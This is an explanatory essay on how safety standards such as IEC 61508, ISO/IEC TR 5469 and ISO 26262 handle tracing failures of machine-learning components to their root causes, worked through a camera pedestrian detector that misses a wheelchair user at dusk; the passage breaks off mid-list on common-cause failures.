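# Tracing Failures of Machine-Learning Components to Their Causes under Safety Standards

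## What tracing a failure to its cause involves

A safety standard is a set of requirements for building equipment that can injure people when it fails, such as the shutdown controls of a chemical plant, the brakes of a car or an infusion pump. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of these standards, and regulators and customers generally expect manufacturers to comply. The standards were developed for hardware and hand-written software, and much in them rests on the assumption that engineers can find out why a component failed and correct it.

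Machine learning makes that assumption harder to maintain. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written code. ISO/IEC (2024) acknowledges in TR 5469, its technical report on functional safety and AI systems, that with such functions "it is difficult to explain why they behave in a particular manner".

For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might use a camera to film the road, a neural network to mark the people and vehicles in each image, and ordinary software to decide from those marks whether to brake. At dusk, a person using a wheelchair crosses ahead. The network does not mark the person, and the car does not slow down. Nothing has obviously broken, and the manufacturer has to work out what to correct.

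### Analysability

The manufacturer needs what software engineers call analysability, which is how well a product lets people diagnose the causes of a failure, judge what a planned change would affect, and find the part to modify. The product quality model ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) places it under maintainability, one of the model's nine quality characteristics for software and other information technology. arc42, a website on software architecture, reproduces the 2023 definition with a note that a product may include mechanisms for analysing its own faults and reporting them before a failure. *Maintainability* gives the older definition, which has "degree of effectiveness and efficiency" where the new one has "capability". Degree is probably the more useful idea, since most products are only partly open to diagnosis.

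ISO/IEC (2026), in a draft of the companion standard ISO/IEC 25023, proposes three measures of analysability, each a ratio X = A/B:

- operations that the product logs, divided by operations that need an audit trail;
- diagnostic functions useful for causal analysis, divided by diagnostic functions present;
- diagnostic functions present, divided by diagnostic functions required.

The three ratios measure the means available for diagnosis, and the draft sets no pass mark for them. The braking system could score a perfect 1 on all three if it logged every image and output, and if its self-tests of the camera, computer and brakes were complete and useful. Even then, its engineers might be unable to tell which part of the network to modify.

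The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 also added safety as a characteristic, with five parts: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. It places analysability, which includes the ability to find the cause of a failure, under maintainability rather than safety.

Safety standards themselves do not seem to use the name. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, comes closest with a set of properties that safety software should have. *Desirable properties of software*, a commentary by the chip maker Analog Devices, lists among them predictability, repeatability, traceable closure of issues and the ability to be safely modified. These are related, since nobody can safely modify a program without some idea of how it works, but none of them requires that people be able to trace a failure to its cause. An annex somewhere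 may still mention it, since most standards are not free to read and the draft third edition of the software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) has about 45 pages on properties of this kind.

According to Analog Devices, developers need not design in each property, because the properties should emerge from following the standard's lifecycle, in which more than 200 requirements contribute to them. It is reasonable to expect this of analysability too in hand-written code, since people can diagnose code that is modular, reviewed and linked to its requirements. But a learned component can go through equally careful planning, review and testing without becoming easier to diagnose.

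### Fault, error, failure and root cause

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that everyday speech uses interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Suppose a requirement sets the distance for emergency braking at 30 metres, but a programmer types 20. The wrong constant is the fault, and it lies dormant until somebody appears between 20 and 30 metres ahead. The software then computes that it need not brake, which is the error, and the car drives on, which is the failure.

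The chain repeats from level to level because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The network's miss is therefore a failure of the network and a fault in the car. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a service meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Their full definition of a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the fault was and may get it wrong.

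Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator needs a place to stop. A root cause is one early enough in the chain that correcting it prevents the failure from recurring. Electropedia's *root cause analysis* (2015), an entry in the IEC's official vocabulary, likewise describes looking for the cause in order to remove it by changing a design, a process or a procedure. Where to stop is partly a choice. Retyping the constant fixes this car model, while finding out why no reviewer compared the constant with the requirement may prevent a similar mistake in the next model.

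CENELEC's *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), the European edition of the IEC's general standard on the method, divides the work into initiation, establishing facts, analysis, validation and presentation of results. Validation is a separate step after analysis, so finding a plausible cause does not complete the investigation. The standard covers only events that have already happened, does not explicitly address safety, and leaves liability out of its scope.

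### Random and systematic failures

Some failures come from wear and chance. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, says that nobody can predict a single such failure with certainty, but the failure rate may be predictable. If a relay fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it fails within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. At one failure per million hours, the chance of losing the relay within 1,000 hours is about one in a thousand. If two such relays fail independently and either can do the job, the chance of losing both in that time is about one in a million. Engineers can therefore manage such failures without asking why a particular relay failed.

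ISO/IEC TR 5469 follows IEC 61508 in defining a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Replacing the part does not help, because the new part has the same flaw. The *Functional Safety Glossary* from Petro Solutions, a training firm, states that repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place. Duplication also helps little, because two computers with the same wrong constant fail on the same pedestrian at the same moment.

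Engineers therefore have to work on causes, which they try to keep out during development and remove if they slip through. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes how the discipline's focus moved from random hardware failures to systematic ones as software took over safety functions. How much rigour a standard demands depends on a grade called the integrity level. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), as *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (Iddir, 2015) notes. Road vehicles have the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), covered in part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), and aviation has the development assurance level (DAL). Developers may then present their results as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

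The detector's miss is a systematic failure. The same network will usually miss the same person again in the same image, and so will every copy of it in every car of that model. ISO 21448, which covers road vehicles, has terms that fit this case more closely. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. Dusk would be a triggering condition, which turns that weakness into hazardous behaviour. But the general definition of a systematic failure assumes "a certain cause" that somebody can identify and modify, and it is unclear whether a learned component's failure has such a cause.

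### A fault tree and a row of failure mode analysis

Engineers do not wait for accidents before they look for causes. A safety analysis is a structured search for how failures arise and spread. One common form, the fault tree, starts from an unwanted event and works down to the events that could produce it. A small tree for the braking system might look like this:

```
No braking for the person ahead
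└─ OR
   ├─ A  No detection reaches the braking software
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ A1  The camera image does not show the person
   │     ├─ A2  The image shows the person, the network marks nobody
   │     └─ A3  The network marks the person, later software drops the mark
   ├─ B  A detection arrives, the braking software issues no command
   └─ C  A command goes out, the car does not slow
      └─ AND
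         ├─ C1  Brake circuit 1 fails
         └─ C2  Brake circuit 2 fails
```

An OR gate's event occurs if any of its branches occurs, and an AND gate's event occurs only if all of them do. The top event therefore occurs if A1, A2, A3 or B occurs, or if C1 and C2 both occur. We can approximate the probability of an OR gate's event by adding its branches' probabilities if they are small, and calculate that of an AND gate's event by multiplying them if the branches are independent.

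The analyst can stop at C1 with a failure rate, because the remedy for a random failure there is a second circuit. Stopping at A2 is less satisfactory, because tests can measure how often the network misses a visible person but don't show what to correct. An analyst who tries to extend the tree below A2 finds no parts of the network whose failures can be described separately.

The other common form is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Gupta, of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes as a bottom-up approach. The analyst takes each component in turn and writes down how it can fail, what would follow and why it might happen. One row could read:

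| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Present control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Marks nobody when a person is in view | Car does not brake, collision | Too few training images of wheelchair users at dusk | Tests on recorded drives | Collect images, retrain, test again |

The cause is the weak entry in the detector's failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) because it is a guess. For a relay, the analyst could write "contact welded shut" based on decades of experience with relays. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies the method to the work that produces a learned component, following an eleven-step reference pipeline that begins with data requests and data collection. This identifies causes that people can act on, but it doesn't establish whether a given flaw in data collection produced a given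 miss.

### Walking back through code and through a network

In conventional code, an engineer traces a wrong output to its cause roughly as follows. Suppose the log shows that a car did not brake for a pedestrian at 25 metres. The engineer replays the recorded inputs, sees that the software issued no brake command, and finds the line responsible, `if distance < 20: brake()`. The condition was false because 25 is not less than 20. The requirement behind that line specifies a threshold of 30 metres. The engineer can find that requirement through traceability, the documented links from each requirement to the design, code, data and tests that address it. When the engineer changes the threshold to 30, the replay ends in braking, and when the engineer changes it back to 20, the failure returns.

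Real debugging is often harder than this. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that are hard to reproduce. But a completed trace ends at something a person wrote, which others can compare with its intended purpose.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function f:

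output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer of units receives the pixels, each later layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, and the last gives a score for "person" in each region of the image. Training sets the weights. The developers supply images in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians, and a program computes a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards the developers freeze the weights. In the simplest arrangement, the network in the car only performs inference, which means running the frozen network on new images.

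The engineer traces this failure the same way, first replaying the dusk image and finding a score of 0.31 for the region with the wheelchair, where the software needs 0.50 to mark a person. The 0.31 is a weighted sum of perhaps a few hundred numbers in the layer before. Each of those comes from a sum over the layer before it, and so on down to the pixels. The engineer can inspect every multiplication but never reaches a number that somebody chose or that a requirement shows to be wrong. No document gives the correct value of any single weight. All the training images together produced the weights, and raising a few of them to lift this score past 0.50 would also change the scores on other images, in ways that nobody can predict by looking at the numbers.

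In Torc's *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025), the engineer Paul Schmitt says the difficulty is that most software safety analysis depends on the software being "highly deterministic". Determinism may not be quite the right word, since a frozen network on the same hardware will usually repeat its result when given the same input. The network lacks a link between its internal values and the designers' requirements. Its data is the nearest thing it has to a detailed specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues, and that specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input.

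### Explainability and transparency are not enough

The terms "explainability" and "transparency" are often used in place of "analysability". Explainability is an AI system's ability to express the factors behind its result in a way people can understand. An explanation method such as SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs, might indicate that the dark background helped lower the score to 0.31. Transparency means that appropriate information about a system's internal processes is available to those who need it. A manufacturer that gave an assessor the network's design, its training records and every weight would have provided much of this information.

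An engineer who knows that the background mattered still does not know which part to modify or what else the change would disturb. Full access to the network's fifty million weights does not, by itself, reveal the cause either. Engineers might also correct the failure without being able to explain in understandable terms what happens inside the network, for example by establishing through careful retraining that a few thousand extra images remove the miss.

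### Candidate causes of the missed wheelchair

The search space for the dusk accident is wider than the network. The National Academies list several reasons why learned vision goes wrong: poor light, gaps in the training data, a tendency to do worse on uncommon cases, wrong or missing labels, and reliance on accidental cues. Their example of an accidental cue is a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. With the specification and the surrounding software added, the candidates for the braking system look like this:

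| Where the cause may lie | What may have happened | A way to test the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The list of road users to detect omits wheelchair users, or the stated conditions exclude dusk | Compare the documents with the event |
| Training data | The collection has hardly any wheelchair users in low light | Add such images, retrain, replay |
| Labels | Annotators left wheelchair users without a box or gave them another class | Recheck and correct the labels, retrain, replay |
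| Training process | Training gained accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones | Give rare cases more influence, retrain, replay |
| Network | It relies on an accidental cue, such as walking legs | Alter the cue in the image and run the network again |
| Sensor | The image is too dark or noisy to show the person | Inspect the image, repeat the scene with a better camera |
| Surrounding software | The network marked the person and a later filter dropped the mark | Read the logs between network and brakes |

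Several of these can be true at once. Avižienis and colleagues note that later examination often traces a system failure to several coexisting faults, and here poor light, scarce data and a strict threshold might each have been harmless alone. The three tests that involve retraining also give weaker evidence than they seem to, because retraining changes all the weights and the miss might have disappeared even without the new images. Checking this requires a comparison run that leaves those images out.

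### Four questions about any standard or investigation

Standards, experiments and accident investigations differ a good deal in what they do about causes, and four questions bring the differences out.

1. *Must anyone find the cause?* A standard can require an investigation after a failure, or it can require only that the manufacturer reduce the risk, for instance by adding a radar.
2. *What counts as a cause?* "The network missed the person" may satisfy one investigator, while another will insist on the gap in the data, or on the decision that left the gap there.
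3. *Must the component, or its records, make finding the cause possible?* A duty to investigate is worth little if nobody kept the image, the version of the weights or the training data.
4. *How does anyone show that a proposed cause is the right one?* With the wrong constant, the engineer put 20 back and the failure returned. The Petro Solutions glossary has the general principle, that simulating the cause of a systematic failure can induce it. For a learned component the equivalent may be a controlled change to the scene, the network or the training data, and it takes more work to rule out other explanations.

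## IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for industrial systems

Some industries have built their own standards on IEC 61508, whose part 3 covers software. The current edition applies to any software that forms part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one (IEC, 2010). India adopted ISO/IEC TR 5469 word for word, and its version, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), is free to read in full. TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but cannot set requirements, so nobody can fail an assessment just for ignoring it.

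A car maker would normally follow ISO 26262 instead. The missed-wheelchair case is still a fair test of the industrial texts, because one of TR 5469's worked examples is a camera network that detects pedestrians.

### What IEC 61508-3 requires of software

The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a template that assessors use to check software against IEC 61508-3. It paraphrases the standard and lists the evidence an assessor should look for. Much of that evidence would help someone trace a failure:

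| Evidence the assessor looks for | Use in tracing a failure |
|---|---|
| Each software safety requirement has its own identifier and a link to a system requirement | The engineer can compare the code with its purpose |
| Developers and verifiers can readily interpret the architecture and the module designs | Somebody other than the original programmer can investigate |
| The architecture describes how the system logs failure information and how people retrieve it | The engineer can replay the event |
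| The developer can rebuild earlier versions and keeps master copies for as long as the software is in service | The engineer can examine the version that failed |
| The developer has checked the source code by static analysis, which examines a program without running it | The engineer can see which inputs and lines could have produced an output |
| Each failed validation test has a recorded reason | Earlier diagnoses are available |
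| Each change has a stated reason, a link to a bug report or change request, and an impact analysis that identifies the area to change | The engineer knows what else to test after a correction |

The row about readily interpretable designs is the closest to analysability.

Assessors also look for structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests run. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the tests must enter every routine. From SIL 2 they must run every statement, and from SIL 3 every branch, so that each `if` evaluates to both true and false. At SIL 4 they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

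None of these techniques is enough alone. For example, the program that brakes below 20 metres instead of the required 30 passes tests at 10 and 40 metres. Those two tests achieve full branch coverage without exposing the fault. A test at 29 metres, just inside the required limit, would expose it, as would a reviewer who followed the link from the line of code to its requirement.

The template contains no general duty to find root causes. It comes closest where it requires reasons for failed validation tests and for modifications, but it doesn't specify how detailed those reasons must be. "The threshold was 20" would be enough, and "the network missed the person" might be too. Part 1 of the standard, which covers management, may contain the duties that apply after an incident in service.

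The standard also has tables that rate techniques at each SIL, and developers have to justify their selection. One of the listed techniques is two-way traceability. Developers use forward links to check whether every requirement has reached the design and the tests, and backward links to check whether everything built corresponds to a requirement. The tables also include data recording and four kinds of failure analysis, among them fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts from an initial event and traces what might follow.

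### The row on "artificial intelligence – fault correction"

One row in the 2010 tables of IEC 61508 mentions AI by name. It is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in the software architecture table. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 it neither recommends AI nor advises against it.

Analog Devices treats this row as guidance on AI in general, but its name and the neighbouring rows suggest a narrower meaning. Those rows cover ways for a running system to cope with faults: retrying after a fault, graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced function) and dynamic reconfiguration. A program that uses AI to repair faults during operation is quite different from a frozen network that detects pedestrians. An assessor could reasonably apply the rating to both, or conclude that the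 tables don't cover the detector. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body for occupational safety standards, describes IEC 61508 as containing "no usable information" on the subject.

TR 5469 does not settle the matter. Its comment on the row is only that the requirement is under review for future editions.

### Usage levels, technology classes and the three stages

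TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The usage level depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety system. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the car:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can act on its output automatically | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to the workshop |
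| B1, B2 | Used only during development; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if it cannot | A tool that writes part of the braking code (B1) |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Cruise control that keeps a longer distance, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of separation | A voice assistant on its own computer |

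The technology class depends on whether existing standards and other known methods are sufficient to achieve safety. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only some of the safety requirements, but developers can identify additional methods to meet the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can contain elements of several classes. In the detector, the C++ libraries that carry out the multiplications would be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

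A model's class depends a good deal on whether people can understand it. If engineers can analyse and verify the learned parameters after training, TR 5469 allows them to follow the existing safety lifecycle, as for Class I. But the parameters of neural networks are often "too complex to be understood, analysed and verified". For these models, Clause 9.3 offers two ways to gain confidence. Engineers can extract an understandable account of the model's behaviour, which is generally harder, or judge the model indirectly from how its developers built it. Most of the clause covers the indirect method, which allows a detector to qualify as Class II even if no one can analyse it.

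TR 5469 describes a "three-stage realization principle" for AI that cannot comply directly with existing standards. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (including training), and processing and generation of outputs (including inference). For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, break them into topics, find methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria. They then combine the criteria in an overall argument, such as an assurance case.

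An investigator could also use the stages to roughly classify the causes of a failure. For example, a shortage of wheelchair images belongs to data acquisition, and training that favoured common cases belongs to knowledge induction. But TR 5469 uses the stages to decide whether to accept a component during development, and it has no procedure for tracing a wrong output to the stage that caused it.

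### What "applicable" means in Annex A

Annex A of TR 5469 comments on each row of the technique tables in IEC 61508-3. Officially, it covers only Class I, and Annex B covers Class II. But many of Annex A's comments are about trained models, which are seldom Class I, so they are the nearest thing to guidance on using these techniques for the detector.

| Technique | Comment in Annex A | What it allows for the detector |
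|---|---|---|
| Fault trees, event trees and related failure analysis | Applicable; the analysis also considers data engineering | A tree down to the network's miss, with possible flaws in the data listed below |
| Static analysis | Works for libraries, can be harder for models, and expresses less than for ordinary code | Checks on the program that runs the network |
| Structural coverage | Works for libraries and the code that describes the model, but expresses less | A high score after very few images |
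| Traceability from system requirements to software requirements | Sometimes difficult for models | A link from "detect pedestrians" to a description of the data |
| Traceability to architecture, design and tests | Applicable | Links between documents, none to individual weights |
| Data recording and analysis | Applicable; includes managing and specifying data sets | Records of which images trained which version |
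| Impact analysis of changes | Applicable; includes operating context and foreseeable reasons for change | A plan for retraining, without a list of affected behaviours |

The sentence about data engineering is the only addition to failure analysis. An engineer could follow it by extending the fault tree below A2, the event in which the network marks nobody although the image shows the person. The new entries might be "few training images of wheelchair users at dusk" and "missing labels", but it is unclear which gate should connect them to A2. An OR gate would mean that either flaw alone is enough for a miss, yet networks often recognise things that were rare in their training data. An AND gate would mean that a miss requires both flaws, which nobody has established either. The engineer could instead give each flaw a probability of leading to a miss, but estimating it would probably require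 training many networks with and without the flaw.

Static analysis also narrows the search less for a learned model than for code. In the program with the wrong constant, data-flow analysis shows that the brake command depends on one variable and one number. In the detector, it shows that the score for "person" depends on a large part of the image and on many weights, so the engineer knows little more about the cause than after replaying the dusk image.

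Structural coverage is almost uninformative for deep networks, which, as Annex A notes, typically have no branching statements. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single daytime photograph can run nearly every statement. The resulting score of close to 100% does not show whether the network was tested on images taken at dusk or images of wheelchairs. Annex A also warns that covering the range of possible inputs can be difficult.

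The comments on traceability are the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the document. For the step from system requirements to software requirements, TR 5469 asks how a developer could define every case of a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair, which is almost exactly the problem in the running example. It suggests a possible approach from two standards for safety sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1. These define the detection of a person in measurable terms, such as a certain number of pixels or samples returning a value within a tolerance. With such a requirement, investigators could at least establish whether the network failed to meet it or whether it didn't cover the case.

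The only comment on the later traceability steps is "applicable". Yet according to clause 9.2.1, the choice of training data, together with the loss function, replaces a formal specification, so there are no individual statements to trace an individual behaviour to. Clause 10.3.3, on making networks smaller, says that even a reduced network has too many parameters for people to understand what each contributes to meeting a requirement, and suggests dividing the network into modules as a practical aid. Perhaps "applicable" refers only to links between documents. These are still possible, but for the detector those links lead back only as far as a data set.

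The comment on impact analysis is more substantial. It advises developers to anticipate what might require a change, such as a detected anomaly, and to define in advance how they will change the model. It does not explain how to work out what a change affects. Clause 9.2.2 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks. If the manufacturer adds training examples of wheelchair users at dusk, the new network might detect cyclists at noon less reliably. Annex A still marks re-verifying only the changed and affected modules as "applicable". For the detector, the changed module is the whole network, and anything that uses its output may be affected, so the cautious choice is to validate everything again.

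"Applicable" means that engineers should not skip a technique, but Annex A rarely explains how to carry it out. Seven of the nine rows on software modification contain only the one standard sentence. At least one verdict also looks doubtful. The annex calls stateless design, in which a program keeps nothing in memory from one calculation to the next, not appropriate for AI without giving a reason, yet a frozen network that handles each image separately is stateless. Annex A is presented as an example and is probably best read as a first sorting of the techniques.

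### The pedestrian detector in Annex B

Annex B of TR 5469 has two examples of Class II technology. One is a car with a mission layer, which perceives the surroundings, plans and steers, and a protection layer, which can order a protective stop or braking. A deep network processes the camera images. TR 5469 gives the network usage level A1 and lists seven properties it should have, each with an open question. For specifiability, the question is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, and for interpretability, it is "How to get insight into design?"

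The example then covers only specifiability in detail. Developers specify the data, including the amount, object classes, weather and location, and set a labeling policy. In one illustration, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%. A table assigns interpretability to the output stage, but the example gives no method for achieving it. TR 5469 nevertheless puts the network in Class II because methods exist that satisfy the properties. It has not shown that such methods exist for interpretability, so the classification seems premature, at least for anyone who will have to trace a failure.

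A data specification would still be useful after the accident at dusk. The sample in Annex B covers several types of road and weather but specifies only daytime images, so an investigator reading one like it would quickly notice that dusk was missing. Like the wrong constant, this is a possible cause that a person wrote down and others can check. Confirming it would take more work, since a network trained only on daytime images may still recognise many people at dusk.

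The other example is a warehouse robot that must stop when something is too close. Its network turns camera images into a depth image, and ordinary software converts this into a three-dimensional view and checks whether anything is too close. This design would make some failures easier to trace. If the robot hit a shelf, engineers could compare the depth image with the measured distance to see whether the network or the later software was wrong. They still could not tell from the weights why a depth value was wrong, but they would have less to search than in a network that went directly from image to "stop".

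### Explanations and records after an incident

Clause 8.3 of TR 5469 contrasts code, which engineers can backtrack through and debug, with complex models, which often store knowledge in ways that differ from human reasoning. According to the clause, an appropriate level of transparency can help developers identify and correct errors, and explainable AI can help analysts investigate an incident afterward if the input data are recorded and reproducible.

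The manufacturer's engineers could use RISE, a method that TR 5469 mentions for models nobody can see inside, only if the car had kept the dusk image. They would hide random parts of the image many times and see how the score of 0.31 changes. IEC 61508-3 requires the design to describe how the system logs failures, but a log that records only detected faults would contain nothing about this event, because the car did not detect that it had missed anybody. According to clause 9.5, recording field data is worth considering "if conditions allow". For engineers to analyse a miss of this kind, the car would have to keep images from before any collision or hard braking, whether or not it had detected a fault.

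Clause 8.4.2 of TR 5469, on changes in the environment, comes closer than any other clause to requiring a search for causes. It recommends that unsafe model output be followed by a careful analysis of the causes and a specification of how the system recovers from dangerous states. It doesn't define what counts as a cause or when the analysis is complete. Clause 9.5, on incidents, only recommends adding reported incidents to the scenarios used in testing. If a network missed a wheelchair at dusk, a manufacturer could add that scenario to its tests without learning why the network missed it.

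According to Clause 9.6, sufficiently explainable AI would allow assurance similar to that in current standards, but requiring it for every Class II system is "currently impractical". For now, the clause suggests partial methods, such as heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision. Engineers would then check whether the explanation is consistent with the safety requirements. An explanation of the middle layers is not enough to justify the behaviour as safe, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it.

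A consistency check does not establish that an explanation is true. A heat map that highlights the outline of the wheelchair would fit the requirements well even if the low score came from the dark background. According to Clause 8.3, information about a decision can be clear and coherent but inaccurate, and correctness is among the points to evaluate. But TR 5469 does not describe an experiment that would establish correctness, comparable to putting the wrong constant back into the code.

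### Fault models and process FMEA

Clause 11.5 concerns analysis before an accident. A fault model is a simplified description of the things that can go wrong, general enough to cover many different physical details. The analyst first describes the system and its elements, and then identifies failure modes for each element, for example with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). This method applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "other than" to whatever an element should deliver. Applied to the training data of the detector, they might give:

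- *no*: the collection has no wheelchair users at all;
- *less*: it has some, but hardly any at dusk;
- *other than*: it has them under the label "bicycle".

For the detector's output, the guide word "no" means a missed person, and "other than" means a person marked as something else. If the fault model is precise enough, analysts can simulate the effect of each fault. For "less", they could remove most of the dusk images from the training data, retrain the detector and count the additional misses. Going through every element this way makes the analysis complete, but only at the chosen level of detail, so it would miss an accidental cue that nobody has thought of.

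TR 5469 lists the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the machine learning and safety lifecycles as relevant to fault models for machine learning. It also recommends process FMEA, which applies FMEA to the steps of a process, to find sources of bias and limitation in training. Torc also applies FMEA to process steps. The clause covers the method in one short paragraph without a sample FMEA row, and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles develops it further. This is still probably the most practical advice on causes in TR 5469, because it directs engineers to steps that people carried out and can change.

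### Edition 3 of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

Both texts will soon have successors. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The final draft of part 3 was registered on 1 June 2026, and voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

IEC (2026) lists several changes that are relevant to finding causes. It says part 2, on hardware and systems, has new requirements for diagnostic functions and clearer ones for traceability. Part 3 has a changed requirement for software functional failure analysis, which examines how each function of a program could fail. A clarification in the scope of part 1 now treats AI as a "software technology class".

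The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 part 1, whose scope the British standards body BSI published for comment, would apply the standard by itself to Class I, and together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 to Class II. The draft scope of part 3, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, has a garbled sentence that seems to include Classes I, II and III. Including Class III would be odd, because TR 5469 defines it by the lack of adequate methods. The final wording may differ from both drafts.

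ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, and the ISO/IEC project entry lists part 1 as "Requirements". Part 2 gives guidance, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes, and part 3 gives examples of application. The specification covers largely the same subjects as TR 5469: AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI as a development tool. The scope published by BSI also includes specific details on machine learning. These scope statements do not mention finding the causes of failures.

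The committee-draft vote on part 3 of TS 22440 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and further stages normally follow before publication. If edition 3 of IEC 61508 keeps the link to TS 22440 and is published first, a manufacturer with a Class II detector will have to meet additional requirements that are not yet final.

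## ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and car makers expect their suppliers to follow it. Part 2, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that come from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. It excludes "nominal performance", which is roughly how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. This exclusion matters a great deal for the accident at dusk. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, and the maker of the braking system would need to follow both.

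### Clauses that presuppose a traceable cause

Several clauses in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 assume that engineers can identify the causes of failures. Part 1 defines the terms (ISO, 2018), and BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) contains the clauses of part 9. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz et al., 2019) lists the documents that part 6 requires.

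| Place in ISO 26262:2018 | Title or wording | Assumption about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, 3.17 and 3.18 | Definitions of cascading failure and common cause failure, both of which use the term "root cause" | Several failures can share a cause that engineers can identify |
| Part 2, 5.1 c) and 5.4.3 | "adequate resolution of identified safety anomalies" | Somebody can tell when a problem has gone away |
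| Part 6, 7.5.2 and 7.5.3 | Safety analysis report and dependent failures analysis report for the software architecture | The software has parts whose failures engineers can describe separately |
| Part 9, clause 7 | Analysis of dependent failures | Engineers can find what links two failures |
| Part 9, clause 8 | Safety analyses | Engineers can work out in advance how failures arise |

The safety analyses in part 9 take place during development. They include identifying conditions and causes that could violate a safety goal, according to *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a guide from the consultancy Model Engineering Solutions. For software architecture, the *Best Practice Guideline* from the industry association ZVEI goes from failure modes to their effect on the safety requirements, then to potential causes and finally to safety measures, much like filling in an FMEA row.

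Model Engineering Solutions adds that ISO 26262 does not include occurrence rates for systematic failures. An analyst therefore could not use a measured miss rate to complete the network's branch of the fault tree.

Clause 5.4.3 in part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety anomalies, was new in 2018 and comes closest to imposing a duty after a failure. But a manufacturer that added a radar could argue that this resolved the anomaly, even if it never explained it. The clause's title also restricts it to anomalies "regarding functional safety", so a missed detection without a malfunction might not count.

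Part 6 comes closest to addressing analysability in its design rules. In the first edition, from 2011, Salay and Czarnecki (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018) counted eight coding guidelines meant to improve consistency and comprehension, and 17 design practices meant to manage complexity. The first guideline topic is "enforcement of low complexity". The program that runs the detector can follow all of these rules, but they don't make its fifty million weights easier to analyse. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that the eight guidelines are not directly relevant to learned models, but they suggest preferring model types with some of the same features, such as low complexity and meaningful names, because people can interpret them more easily.

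### Two networks with one root cause

Dependent failure analysis applies to learned components better than most of the standard does. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second network, and the car brakes if either network detects a person. Each network misses one in a thousand wheelchair users at dusk. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person about once in a million cases. But if both were trained on data with hardly any such images, they may miss mostly the same people, and the joint rate could stay close to one in a thousand. Under part 1's definitions, this would be a common cause failure, with the gap in the data as the root cause.

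Radlak and colleagues, from the safety consultancy exida, give examples of what such an analysis might find in a system that detects road lanes:

- two networks have similar architectures and the same training data;
- both networks depend on one camera;
- developers built both with the same machine learning framework, so a fault in a common type of layer would affect both;
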